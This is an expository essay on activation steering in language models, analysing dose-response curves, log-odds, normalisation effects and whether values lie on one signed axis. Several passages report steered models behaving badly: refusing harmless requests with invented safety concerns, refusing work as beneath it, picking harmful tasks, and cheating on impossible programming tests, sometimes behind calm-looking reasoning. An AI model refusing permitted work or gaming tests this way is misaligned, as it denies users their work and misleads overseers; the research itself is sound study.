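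Averaging probabilities over prompts can also bend a straight line. Suppose one prompt starts at b = −3 and another at b = +3, with k = 1.5 for both. At doses of 0, 1, 2 and 3, their average probability is 50%, 59%, 75% and 91%. The log-odds of those averages are 0, 0.35, 1.09 and 2.30, which curve upwards even though each prompt's own log-odds rise by 1.5 per unit of dose. Where possible, it is better to convert each prompt's probability to log-odds before averaging.

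### Odd and even parts

A symmetric test makes it possible to split any response R into two parts:

Odd part: O(α) = [R(α) − R(−α)]/2

Even part: E(α) = [R(α) + R(−α)]/2 − R(0)

The odd part, O(α), changes sign when the dose changes sign, and the even part, E(α), is the same at α and −α. The measured response is the sum of the unsteered response and these two parts: R(α) = R(0) + O(α) + E(α).

Suppose the log-odds of picking a task are 0.4 without steering, 2.6 at a dose of +2 and −3.0 at a dose of −2. The odd part of the change is (2.6 + 3.0)/2 = 2.8, and the even part is (2.6 − 3.0)/2 − 0.4 = −0.6. The sign-dependent effect raised the log-odds by 2.8 at +2 and lowered them by 2.8 at −2, while some other effect lowered them by 0.6 at both doses.

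A linear value direction produces a curve with an odd part of kα and no even part, but only when the response is measured in log-odds. On the probability scale, equal steps in opposite directions have unequal effects if the baseline is not 50%.

Damage should be mostly even because it depends mainly on how far the activation moves. For small doses, the response is approximately

R(α) ≈ R(0) + α(g·v) + ½α²(vᵀHv)

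where g is the gradient of the readout at the unsteered activation and H describes how that gradient changes nearby. The first-order term is odd and the second-order term is even. For a direction that drives the readout, g·v is large. For a random direction, it is close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive, so mainly the even term remains. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) builds on a related assumption, treating the change that steering causes on unrelated questions as random.

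In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of effect on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Preference log-odds compare the chances of two opposite answers to the same prompt. Utility log-odds compare the chance of giving either answer with the chance of producing anything else. Preference changed almost linearly at small doses, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero and fell on both sides, as an even effect should.

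The split does not separate value from damage perfectly, as the formula that Xu and colleagues fit to preference makes clear:

log-odds = (kα + β)D(α) + b

D measures how well the later layers can still process the activation. Suppose it is 1 at zero dose and falls equally for positive and negative doses. The odd part is then kαD(α), and the even part is β(D(α) − 1). Damage shrinks the odd part, but the even part stays at zero if β = 0, so an even part of zero does not rule damage out. Xu and colleagues also let D fall at different rates on the two sides, which adds some damage to the odd part. Their formula explains more than 95% of the variance in most settings, but with up to nine adjustable constants it could fit many curves.

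Splitting a response into odd and even parts can change how a result is interpreted. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports steering an OLMo model with a probe's direction for a category of story content labelled "social". At a strength of 16, the positive dose raised the readout by about 17 percentage points over no steering, and the negative dose lowered it by about 24. The odd part is 20.7 points and the even part is −3.6. A random direction at the same strength also lowered the readout, by 6.6 points, so a general downward effect of steering may explain why the negative dose produced the larger change. When the strength doubled to 32, the odd part grew to 29.4 points while the even part stayed at about −3.3.

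These figures are in percentage points, so compression near the ends of the scale may have contributed to the even part. The experiment used a single random direction, and the experimenters would also need to reverse it to learn whether its effect was even.

The effect of steering on ability can also depend on the sign of the dose. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), some small positive doses raised the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss.

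A common summary of steering omits the even part of the response. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines steerability as the slope of the best-fit line through the average responses at different doses, which is an estimate of k. If the doses are symmetric, each pair contributes α[R(α) − R(−α)] to the slope, and the even part cancels. A vector could therefore have high steerability even if the even part of its response lowers the readout equally at +α and −α.

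### A model simple enough to solve

When a model writes free text, it chooses each token from thousands of candidates. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out how steering affects all of these candidates in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The simplified model has no attention or normalisation. It stores one freely adjustable vector for each training context and multiplies that vector by a matrix to score the possible next tokens.

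They also simplify the data by making each concept a separate set of tokens. For example, small letters, capitals and Greek letters could be three concepts. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after any other. Nothing else about the context affects the token's probability. Finally, they assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities match those in the data.

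The steering vector is the mean difference between contexts that belong to the target concept and contexts that do not. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z after the first group of contexts minus its average after the second. Steering then changes the probability of z from p(z) to

p_α(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)e^(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over all tokens z′. M is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. The log-odds between any two tokens change by exactly α times the difference in their M, so the linear prediction holds for a choice between two answers.

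The probability of a single token behaves differently. It rises only while the token's M exceeds the average M of the tokens that the model is likely to produce. That average increases with the dose and eventually overtakes almost every token. For example, suppose "glad" has M = 1, "joyful" has M = 2 and all other words have M = 0:

| Dose | "glad" | "joyful" | All other words | Log-odds of either joy word |
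|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 1.0% | 90.0% | −2.2 |
| 2 | 31.5% | 25.9% | 42.6% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 13.8% | 83.7% | 2.5% | 3.7 |
| 6 | 2.2% | 97.8% | 0.1% | 7.5 |

The probability of "glad" falls above a dose of about 2 because "joyful" takes probability from it, even though the encoding is linear throughout. An experimenter who measured only "glad" might wrongly conclude that the vector works up to that dose and then damages the model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except that tokens with the highest M keep rising and those with the lowest keep falling. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower doses than tokens inside it.

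For a whole concept, they add up the probabilities of its tokens. The log-odds of producing any of them are r + ν(α), where r is the value without steering and ν(α) is the effect of the dose. If the concept has n tokens, their average probability changes by

Δp = [tanh((r + ν(α))/2) − tanh(r/2)] / (2n)

The function tanh is a logistic curve stretched to run from −1 to 1, so this is the same S-shape, but ν(α) need not be a straight line. In the example, equal increases in dose raise the log-odds by 2.5, then 3.4, then 3.9, because "joyful" responds more strongly than "glad" and gradually becomes dominant. The theorem guarantees only that ν rises for the target concept and never exceeds a line of fixed slope, so a mild upward bend in the log-odds is compatible with a linear code.

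Concepts other than the target can follow two other patterns. If all of a concept's tokens have the lowest M, its probability falls steadily as the dose rises. If none of its tokens has the highest or lowest M, its probability approaches zero at both extremes. (Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that it returns to its unsteered level, but the limit they prove is zero.) An untargeted value could thus decline at both positive and negative doses because probability shifts to other tokens, even if the model is undamaged.

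### The cost of a small dose

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text: it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, for small doses in their simplified model, steering raises it by about

ΔCE ≈ ½Vα²

where V is the variance of M over the tokens likely to come next, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy. From the bottom of a valley, a small step in either direction leads up.

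Earlier experiments had suggested these shapes. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) models the effect on a concept as proportional to tanh(α), and reports that cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) grows roughly with α².

According to the theorem, the quadratic rule holds only near a dose of zero. In the joy-word example, the rule gives an increase of 0.059 at doses of both +1 and −1. The exact increases are 0.088 at +1 and 0.042 at −1, so the positive dose already does about twice as much harm.

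Real models are not perfectly trained either, which brings back a term in α. Its coefficient is the average M under the model's predictions minus the average M in the data. If joyful words are less common in the model's predictions than in real text, the coefficient is negative, so a small positive dose improves the predictions and a small negative dose worsens them. The uneven MMLU scores on Gemma-2-2B may have a similar cause, although MMLU measures accuracy rather than cross-entropy. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' conclusion that steering necessarily harms overall performance is therefore proved only for a perfectly trained model.

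### Why normalisation flattens the curve

Transformers rescale the residual-stream vector before each layer and again before scoring the next token. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length and multiplies each entry by a fixed constant, leaving mostly information about direction. This loses little information about the concepts that researchers usually steer. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, probes given only an activation's direction recognised concepts about as well as probes given the whole vector, while probes given only its length did little better than chance.

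Rescaling makes large doses less effective. Suppose the value direction is perpendicular to the activation, and δ is the dose as a fraction of the activation's length. After division by the new length, the component along the value direction is

δ / √(1 + δ²)

Doses of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 give components of 0.45, 0.71, 0.89 and 0.97. No dose can push the component past 1, so the log-odds themselves level off. The choice test on Gemma used doses of up to 0.06 of the activation norm, where rescaling reduces the component by only about 0.2%. A plateau in the log-odds within that range would need another explanation.

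Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove what happens at the extreme in a full transformer. If the experimenter adds αv at some layer, the vector at the end of the network is

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is everything that the later layers add. Each of those layers normalises its input, so R(α) stays within fixed bounds however large the dose becomes. Eventually αv swamps the other two terms, and the final normalisation leaves only the direction of v, or of −v for negative doses. The scores for the next token are then the same for every prompt.

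The proof does not depend on how the experimenter found v or what v represents. A random vector would also produce a plateau, so a plateau at extreme doses is no evidence about whether v represents a value.

In this limit, with RMSNorm, reversing v reverses the sign of every score. The log-odds between two answers therefore level off at some value c on one side and −c on the other, regardless of their starting value. The odd part approaches c, and the even part approaches −R(0), because the model's original leaning has disappeared.

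This could explain why the probabilities that Bigelow and colleagues measured drifted back to 50%. In their test, the answer that fits the persona is "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half. If an extreme dose makes the model say "yes" with probability q whatever the statement, it matches the persona with probability q on the first half and 1 − q on the second, which averages to exactly 50%. An average of 50% therefore doesn't show that the model is answering at random, since a model that said "yes" every time would get the same average.

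### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to models with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy and mathematics. For each vector, they typically compared 500 texts expressing the concept with 500 that the model had written from an empty prompt.

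To measure how often a concept appeared, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every dose. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, judged whether each continuation expressed the concept. They also measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text.

| Prediction | What the proof covers | Result in the eleven models |
|---|---|---|
| Most single-token probabilities rise and then fall | Simplified model only | Seen across models, most clearly in middle and late layers |
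| The target concept follows a tanh-shaped curve | Simplified model only | Mostly, with exceptions |
| Cross-entropy rises with α² near zero | Simplified model only | A U-shape near zero in all models |
| Very large doses make outputs independent of the prompt | Transformers with normalisation | Cross-entropy levels off, as the proof implies |

The simplified model predicts the shapes of the curves better than it predicts which tokens become most probable. It implies that the tokens with the highest M should be the most probable at large doses. This was generally true when Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered the last layer, but not when they steered middle layers. The most probable words there were still usually related to the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy. The later layers evidently transform the vector in ways that the simplified model leaves out.

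The concept curves were not always S-shaped. They were erratic when the vector was applied at an early layer, and less consistent on Llama 2 than on other models. The curves for lying were less regular than those for joy. At some layers and doses, the most likely next token was a hyphen or a full stop, so the text degenerated into punctuation and no longer expressed the concept.

Mistakes by the judge caused another departure from the expected curve. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured presence of the concept rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. Most of that first rise disappeared once they gave the judge examples of related words that should not count.

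The original instructions to the judge were also lenient because they accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. A model that repeated "happiness" whatever the prompt would score close to 100% for joy. The flat top of a concept curve may therefore reflect both the saturation that a linear code predicts and the loss of information about the prompt that normalisation causes. Measuring the log-odds of fixed answers to several prompts would help separate these effects. Under a linear code, the differences between prompts persist as the dose grows, whereas under normalisation they shrink towards zero.

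## What does it show when opposite doses have opposite effects?

If a value direction acts linearly, reversing the dose reverses the change in the log-odds. Three studies from 2026 report effects that seem to fit this pattern. In Gemma-3-27B, a vector controlled which of two tasks the model picked. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, emotion vectors raised or lowered the model's ratings of activities. In Qwen3-8B, a vector made the model more or less confident in its own reasoning. But the experimenters reversed something different in each study, and at least one of the curves had to be symmetric.

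### Steering a choice between two tasks

Gilg and colleagues took the vector in the Gemma study from a probe of the model's task preferences. They compared 20 layers to decide where to add it. Adding it controlled the model's choices only between about layers 17 and 26 and worked best at layer 23, although the probe predicted preferences best at layer 32.

In the main test, the choice rate swung from about 1% to about 99%. The test used 150 pairs of tasks, balanced between harmless pairs, harmful pairs and mixed pairs with one of each. Each pair appeared in both orders. The swing was similar on the mixed pairs, so the vector could make the model choose a task it would normally avoid.

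Gilg and colleagues chose ±0.06 as the endpoints after seeing the results. Their first trials stopped at 0.05, and in a later sweep they found that the text became less coherent beyond 0.06, though about 90% of answers were still coherent at 0.10. The choice of endpoints hardly affects a swing of 98 percentage points, but it would affect a claim about where the curve flattens.

The vector seems to affect how the model processes each task, before it chooses one. Gilg and colleagues took the activation at the token that closes the user's message and pasted it into a prompt with the same tasks in the opposite order. Doing this at any single layer from 28 to 34 flipped the model's choice more than half the time, while doing it at layer 24 or earlier almost never did. The model therefore seems to store its choice at that token a few layers after those where steering works best.

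### Why the curve had to be symmetric

The dose-response curve is symmetric around 50%, so the choice rate rises as much at a dose of +0.06 as it falls at −0.06. The design guarantees this symmetry for any vector, so it is not evidence of a linear code.

Suppose a prompt offers tasks A and B. Let f(α) be the probability that the model picks A when A receives a dose of α and B receives −α. The same trial also tests B at a dose of −α. Averaging the tests of A with the tests of B gives the rate at which the model picks the steered task:

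S(α) = [f(α) + 1 − f(−α)]/2

The averaging discards the even part of f, so S(α) is 0.5 plus the odd part, and S(−α) = 1 − S(α) for any f. For example, suppose the model picks A 50% of the time without steering, 90% of the time at +0.06, and 50% of the time at −0.06. The averaged curve runs from 30% to 70%, even though only the positive dose changed how often the model picked A.

In the published figures, the choice rates at the two extremes add up to exactly 1. The rates were 0.059 and 0.941 when Gemma played an evil character, and 0.099 and 0.901 when Gilg and colleagues moved the character's instructions to an earlier message.

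Even without the averaging, the curve would tend to be symmetric, because every trial contains a positive and a negative dose. Let g(α) be the amount that a dose of α adds to a task's appeal. If the two tasks start out equally attractive and their effects add up, the log-odds of picking A are

g(α) − g(−α)

This expression always changes sign when α does. Suppose positive doses do nothing (g = 0) and a negative dose lowers a task's appeal by 5. The log-odds are then +5 when A gets the positive dose and −5 when it gets the negative one, so the choice rate runs from 0.7% to 99.3%. A vector that could only lower a task's appeal would therefore produce almost the same curve that Gilg and colleagues measured.

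### Steering one task at a time

Gilg and colleagues also steered only one of the two tasks, which allowed positive and negative doses to have effects of different sizes. The total swing in the model's choices fell to about 50 percentage points, roughly half the swing from steering both tasks. When at least one task was harmful, positive and negative doses had effects of similar size. When both were harmless, a large enough negative dose made the model avoid the steered task every time, but positive doses barely changed how often the model chose it, which stayed near 50%. They suspect that the model already values most harmless tasks about as highly as it can.

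On pairs with a harmful task, the same vector, applied to the same words, could make the model more or less likely to choose a task, depending on the dose. This is better evidence of reversibility than the two-task curve. On harmless pairs, the vector mostly made the model less likely to choose the task.

The vector also worked when Gemma played other characters. Gilg and colleagues wrote prompts for six, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character, and used the same vector they had derived from the default assistant. With both tasks steered, the choice rate rose from about 5% to about 95% on average, and by at least 81 percentage points for every character. Positive doses also raised the evil character's choice rate more when both tasks were harmless, to above 70% even though only one task was steered.

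With a positive dose, the evil character picked the steered task even when it was the harmless one. This counts against the idea that the vector only makes the model follow its character's instructions more closely, because the dose would then push the evil character towards the harmful task, whichever task was steered. The probe also predicted the evil character's preferences with a correlation of 0.24, although those preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's.

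The default assistant's probe does not transfer to every character. Gilg and colleagues also trained Qwen-3.5-122B to play a sadistic character, rather than prompting it to, and the probe failed to predict that character's preferences (correlation −0.10). Their steering results cover only prompted characters in Gemma.

In open-ended conversation, opposite doses could have similar effects. At −0.05, the model refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns to justify this. At +0.05, it refused work as beneath it. Asked to rate its willingness out of 10, it answered 0 at the negative end and 12 at the positive end. An experimenter who measured only refusals would have seen an even effect (the same change at both doses) and missed the odd effect (opposite changes) on the model's attitude.

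### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, without using the word for it. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues.

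The experiment measured the model's preferences by asking it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 prompts. The choices gave each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone rated 2,465, formatting data into tables rated 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings rated 583.

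The emotion vectors predicted these ratings. When the model read an activity, activation along the "blissful" vector correlated with the activity's rating at 0.71, and activation along the "hostile" vector correlated at −0.74.

Sofroniew and colleagues then added an emotion vector over the words of half the activities, at 0.5 times the activation norm across a band of middle layers, and left the other half alone. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so an activity with a 212-point lead wins about 77% of comparisons, and one with a 303-point deficit wins about 15%.

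The test covered 35 emotion vectors in all. If adding any large vector made an activity less attractive, all 35 should have lowered the ratings. Instead, each vector's effect correlated at 0.85 with how well it had predicted the ratings beforehand. This makes general disturbance an unlikely explanation.

However, Sofroniew and colleagues produced the opposite effects by adding two different vectors, "blissful" and "hostile", not by reversing the dose of one. Subtracting the "blissful" vector might lower the ratings by 212 points, by 50 points or not at all. For the same reason, the difference between 212 and 303 is not evidence that either vector has a larger effect in one direction than in the other.

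Subtracting one emotion vector can have different effects from adding the vector for its apparent opposite. Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes tests in which the model faced programming tasks with impossible requirements. Subtracting the "calm" vector and adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating by about the same amount. When calm was reduced, the model wrote outbursts in capital letters and questioned in its output whether it was supposed to cheat. The model with added desperation sometimes cheated while its reasoning still read as composed and methodical. A dose-response curve for cheating alone would not show this difference.

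The geometry of the vectors makes such differences likely. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the main axis of variation among the vectors runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and accounts for only 26% of the variance. The next axis roughly tracks an emotion's intensity and accounts for another 15%. Two emotions at opposite ends of the pleasantness axis can therefore differ in many other ways.

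### Confidence and backtracking in Qwen

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) added and subtracted a single vector. They were looking for value in the reinforcement-learning sense of expected success.

Jiang and colleagues built the vector from 300 synthetic conversations about a guessing game. In each one, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and a user replies +1 or −1. Once the player has worked out the rule, it writes a paragraph that satisfies the rule partway through. They fed these conversations to Qwen3-8B and subtracted the average activation before the point where the paragraph satisfies the rule from the average activation after it. For 25 rules not used to build the vector, a random token from after that point scored higher along the vector than a random token from before it more than 95% of the time.

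Tokens near the end of a paragraph also differ from those near the start for other reasons, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the vector may include quirks of the game. Their tests on mathematics and programming are therefore more convincing. On competition mathematics problems, activation along the vector was lower in solutions with phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider", and it dropped when the model changed course.

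They then steered the model at layer 21 and measured several outcomes:

| What they measured | Positive dose | Negative dose |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" when asked if its answer is correct | More often | Less often |
| "Yes" when asked if its answer is incorrect | Less often | More often |
| Solutions that backtrack | Fewer | More |
| Comments and lines of code in programs | Fewer | More |
| Picking an option after steering over its words in the prompt | Less often at large doses | Less often at large doses |

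The two questions about correctness show that the vector does more than promote the word "yes", which would have raised the rate of "yes" for both. Suppose a dose changes the model's confidence by c and its general tendency to say "yes" by y. The rate of "yes" then changes by about y + c for "Is it correct?" and y − c for "Is it incorrect?" If those changes were +30 and −20 percentage points, c would be 25 and y would be 5.

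In a check on other layers, Jiang and colleagues counted only valid outputs and left out any dose at which more than half of the output was degenerate. These exclusions make confidence easier to measure, but they also remove some of the damage that would otherwise appear in the even part of the response.

The last row of the table shows the vector's limits. Jiang and colleagues offered the unmodified model a list of words and applied the vector over one of them, as Gilg and colleagues had done with tasks. The model picked that word about 38% of the time without steering and less often at large doses of either sign, which is the pattern that general disturbance would produce.

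Another vector from the same game did affect the choice. It comes from comparing the paragraph in which the player first satisfies the rule, before any approval, with the next paragraph, written after the user has approved. Jiang and colleagues interpret it as tracking how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn approval. When the vector was added over a word, the model picked that word 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%.

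They found the same division when they trained 50 copies of the model to prefer particular words. When the preferred word appeared in the model's own answer, the value axis ranked it highest among the options 36% of the time after training, up from 21% before. In a comparison on ten of these copies, the rate rose only from 19.3% to 20.2% when the word appeared in the user's prompt, while the approval vector ranked the preferred word higher in both places. The value axis therefore seems to concern how the model's own attempt is going. The clean reversal of its effect on confidence does not show that it represents what the model prefers.

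### What a reversal can establish

Small opposite doses of nearly any vector, even a random one, have opposite effects. A small dose α of a vector v changes the readout by approximately α(g·v), where g is the readout's gradient, and this change switches sign when α does. For a random vector, the effect is usually too small to notice. Suppose the preference vector pointed exactly along the gradient and raised the log-odds from 0 to 4.6, and so the probability from 50% to 99%. A typical random vector in Gemma has a cosine of about 0.014 with that direction, so the same dose would change the log-odds by about 0.06 and the probability by less than 2 percentage points.

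A reversal is informative when it is much larger than those random vectors produce, persists at doses where the approximation could fail, and appears on prompts that the experimenter did not use to build the vector. The preference vector passes these tests when Gilg and colleagues use it to steer one task in pairs that include a harmful task. The value axis transfers from a guessing game to mathematics, which is hard to explain as an accident of how Jiang and colleagues built it.

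Reversing the dose also works as a control. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports gains in accuracy that disappeared when the vector changed sign, and treats them as evidence that the steered concept interacts with the skill being tested, not that steering disturbs the model in general.

Large, repeatable opposite effects from opposite doses support the claim that an experimenter can use the vector to push a behaviour in either direction. They don't establish that the model represents bad and good as opposite ends of a single scale.

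### One axis or two one-sided features

A model could represent how much it likes a task on one signed axis, with negative numbers for tasks it dislikes. Or it could use two features that never go below zero, one for what is good about the task and one for what is bad, and subtract the second from the first.

Consider a task that the model neither likes nor dislikes. On the one-axis code, its position is 0, and each unit of dose moves it by 1. On the two-feature code, both features are 0, and each unit of dose adds 1 to the input of the good feature and subtracts 1 from the input of the bad feature. Each feature passes on its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

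| Dose | Position on one axis | Good feature | Bad feature | Preference on either code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| +2 | +2 | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The curves are identical because max(0, α) − max(0, −α) = α. Both are straight lines, and reversing the dose exactly reverses the effect. In the two-feature code, however, positive doses work only through one feature and negative doses only through the other.

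One-sided features are plausible because many of a transformer's neurons pass on positive inputs and block most negative ones. Interpretability researchers also often describe activations using one-sided features. A sparse autoencoder, for example, represents an activation as a sum of a few features, each with a strength of zero or more. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) examined the 100 features that differed most between the positive and negative prompts used to build each steering vector. About half were more active on the negative prompts. Adding such a vector therefore raises some features and lowers others, as in the two-feature example.

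The codes are also hard to tell apart with probes. Gilg and colleagues found that telling Gemma "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" changed the probe's scores for tasks about cheese along with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. But a linear probe fitted to two features, one for good and one for bad, would add the first and subtract the second, so its scores would also move in both directions.

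They did find that preferences occupy more than one direction. After removing the probe's direction from the activations, they trained a second probe on what was left. It tracked the preferences of various characters almost as well as the original (median correlation 0.55, against 0.58) but, unlike the original, did not generalise across topics. This counts against the idea that preferences lie strictly on a single axis, though the extra direction may not necessarily separate good from bad.

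### What the geometry of good and bad can reveal

If good and bad lie on one axis, the vectors from neutral to good and from neutral to bad should point in opposite directions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors for emotions such as joy and sadness have negative cosine similarity. But subtracting the average over all emotions can produce this result by itself. Suppose pleasant emotions have activations of (1, 0) and unpleasant ones have activations of (0, 1), which are perpendicular. If there are equally many of each, the average is (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which are exact opposites.

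Comparing each side with neutral examples avoids this problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models that learned to move through a maze in which some symbols brought rewards and others punishments. The vectors for rewarded and punished moves were nearly opposite, and stayed so when the experimenters compared each with neutral moves alone. Steering with the punishment vector made the models refuse, backtrack and express uncertainty, while steering with the reward vector had the opposite effects. These effects also appeared in models that had never been exposed to the maze. This is the best evidence here for a single signed axis, though it concerns how well the model is doing rather than which of two tasks it prefers.

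In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) found a different shape, a V with neutral near the point and the positive and negative emotions along separate arms. They had Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B identify the emotion in Reddit comments, then trained a classifier on the activations for each pair of emotions to tell the two apart. They then mapped the emotions, using each classifier's accuracy as the distance between its two emotions.

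Two one-sided features would produce such a V. So would a signed axis for pleasantness combined with a second axis for intensity, since strong emotions of either kind are intense. In fact these can be two descriptions of the same plane:

pleasantness = (good − bad)/√2

intensity = (good + bad)/√2

Rotating the map by 45 degrees converts one description into the other, so the map's shape alone can't show which quantities the later layers use. The map also describes emotions the model recognises in other people's comments, and these may differ from the model's own preferences.

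### An experiment that would separate them

The codes make different predictions when an experimenter changes only the good side. The experimenter would collect tasks that the model likes, dislikes and is indifferent to, and subtract the average activation for the indifferent tasks from the average for the liked ones. On the one-axis code, this difference lies along the whole axis. On the two-feature code, it captures only the good feature. Removing it from four kinds of task should then have these effects:

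| Task | Preference before | After removal, on one axis | After removal, with two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked (good 3, bad 0) | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Disliked (good 0, bad 3) | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Mixed (good 3, bad 3) | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Dull (good 0, bad 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The disliked and mixed tasks are the ones that distinguish a single-axis code from a two-feature code. A mixed task might be a fascinating programming problem whose solution would help a thief, and a dull one might be putting a list in alphabetical order. A single axis puts both at 0. If good and bad are separate features, removing the good one leaves the mixed task with only the bad one.

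Ablation may be too weak a test in Gemma, since removing the entire preference direction hardly changed its choices. Adding the direction is another way to test whether the model has separate good and bad features or a single axis. If it has two features, a dose of +1 on the mixed task raises the good feature to 4 and lowers the bad one to 2, so the preference rises by 2. On the dull task, the bad feature is already at 0 and can't fall, so the same dose raises the preference by only 1. Negative doses lower the preference by the same amounts. The slope for mixed tasks should therefore be twice the slope for dull tasks, whereas the slopes should be equal if there is a single axis. If the dull task's inputs to the two features are well below zero, small doses of either sign should have no effect on that task.

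The experimenter would need to steer one task at a time and choose mixed and dull tasks that the model picks equally often without steering. Otherwise a difference in slope might only reflect different starting points on the curve.

Gilg and colleagues have already created suitable mixed tasks. They told Gemma that it loved one subject and found another tedious, then offered it tasks that combined the two, such as a mathematics problem about cheese. On these tasks, changes in the probe's scores correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.88. Either code would produce that result, because each allows good and bad to cancel out. To find out whether the slopes differ, researchers could steer the model at the same small positive and negative doses on the cheese problem and on a problem about neither subject.

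## Why can one sign work better than the other?

When Gilg and colleagues steered only one of two harmless tasks in Gemma, negative doses worked much better than positive ones. A result like this may mean that the model represents dislike differently from liking. But one sign can also look stronger because of how often the model chose the option before steering.

Suppose a model picks an option 90% of the time without steering. Its log-odds are log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A dose that adds 2 raises them to 4.2, which is a probability of 98.5%. The opposite dose lowers them to 0.2, which is a probability of 55%. Both doses shift the log-odds by the same amount, but one raises the probability by 8.5 percentage points and the other lowers it by 35. This is because a small change in the log-odds changes a probability p by p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 at a baseline of 50%, 0.09 at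 90% and 0.01 at 99%.

Experimenters can address this by reporting log-odds and by choosing options that the model picks about half the time without steering. It is best to do both, because log-odds estimated from a few trials are unreliable. If the model picks an option in 20 trials out of 20, the estimated odds are 20 to 0 and their logarithm is infinite. Statisticians usually add half a trial to each side, which gives odds of 20.5 to 0.5 and log-odds of 3.7. With the same correction, a baseline of 18 out of 20 has log-odds of 2.0, so a positive dose can appear to add at most 1.7, while a negative dose can appear to subtract as much as 5.7. Calculating the log-odds directly from the model's scores for the two answers avoids this problem.

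Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, give an empirical example of a baseline that hides an effect. They measured how strongly models prefer one order of a pair of words, such as "men and women" over "women and men", in eight languages. In Qwen3-4B, many of the preferences in Japanese and Chinese were close to 0 or 1, and steering barely moved them. For example, the probability of "men and women" stayed almost exactly 1 in both languages. Preferences in Indonesian and Russian were less extreme, and the same doses visibly changed them.

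Despite these results, the vector may work just as well in Japanese as in Russian. Subtracting 2 from the log-odds lowers a probability of 99.9% only to 99.3%, but it lowers a probability of 50% to 12%. Yang and colleagues calculated each preference from the log-odds, which are the difference between the log-probabilities of the two phrases. Plotting the log-odds would show whether the vector's effects really differ between the two languages.

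Their experiment shows a ceiling but doesn't show a difference between signs. They trained the probe behind the vector to predict how lopsided a preference was, regardless of which order it favoured. Large positive doses flattened the preferences, which is the opposite of what the probe's reading would suggest. Negative doses also weakened the preference for "men and women" in languages where it was strong but not extreme.

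Counts have a similar problem because they cannot fall below zero. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that subtracting one feature made a model check its answer from several perspectives 9 times per response instead of 13. The equal and opposite change would be a rise to 17 on a linear scale, but to about 19 on a logarithmic scale.

A comparison between signs can also go wrong when the two signs are tested on different texts. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) describes steering a model between calm and storm as it continued passages from Joseph Conrad's novel. Steering from calm to storm was easier than steering from storm to calm. But one sign was applied to calm passages and the other to stormy ones, so the vector may be stronger in one direction, or the model may be harder to steer away from the subject of a stormy passage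 than a calm one. Steering a neutral passage both ways would help to separate these explanations.

### Asymmetry that the baseline does not explain

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reviews earlier findings that models are often easier to steer one way than the other along the same dimension. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil et al., 2026) provides a useful measure of how unequal the two directions are. The audit varied the prompts rather than the models' activations, but the measure suits steering equally well.

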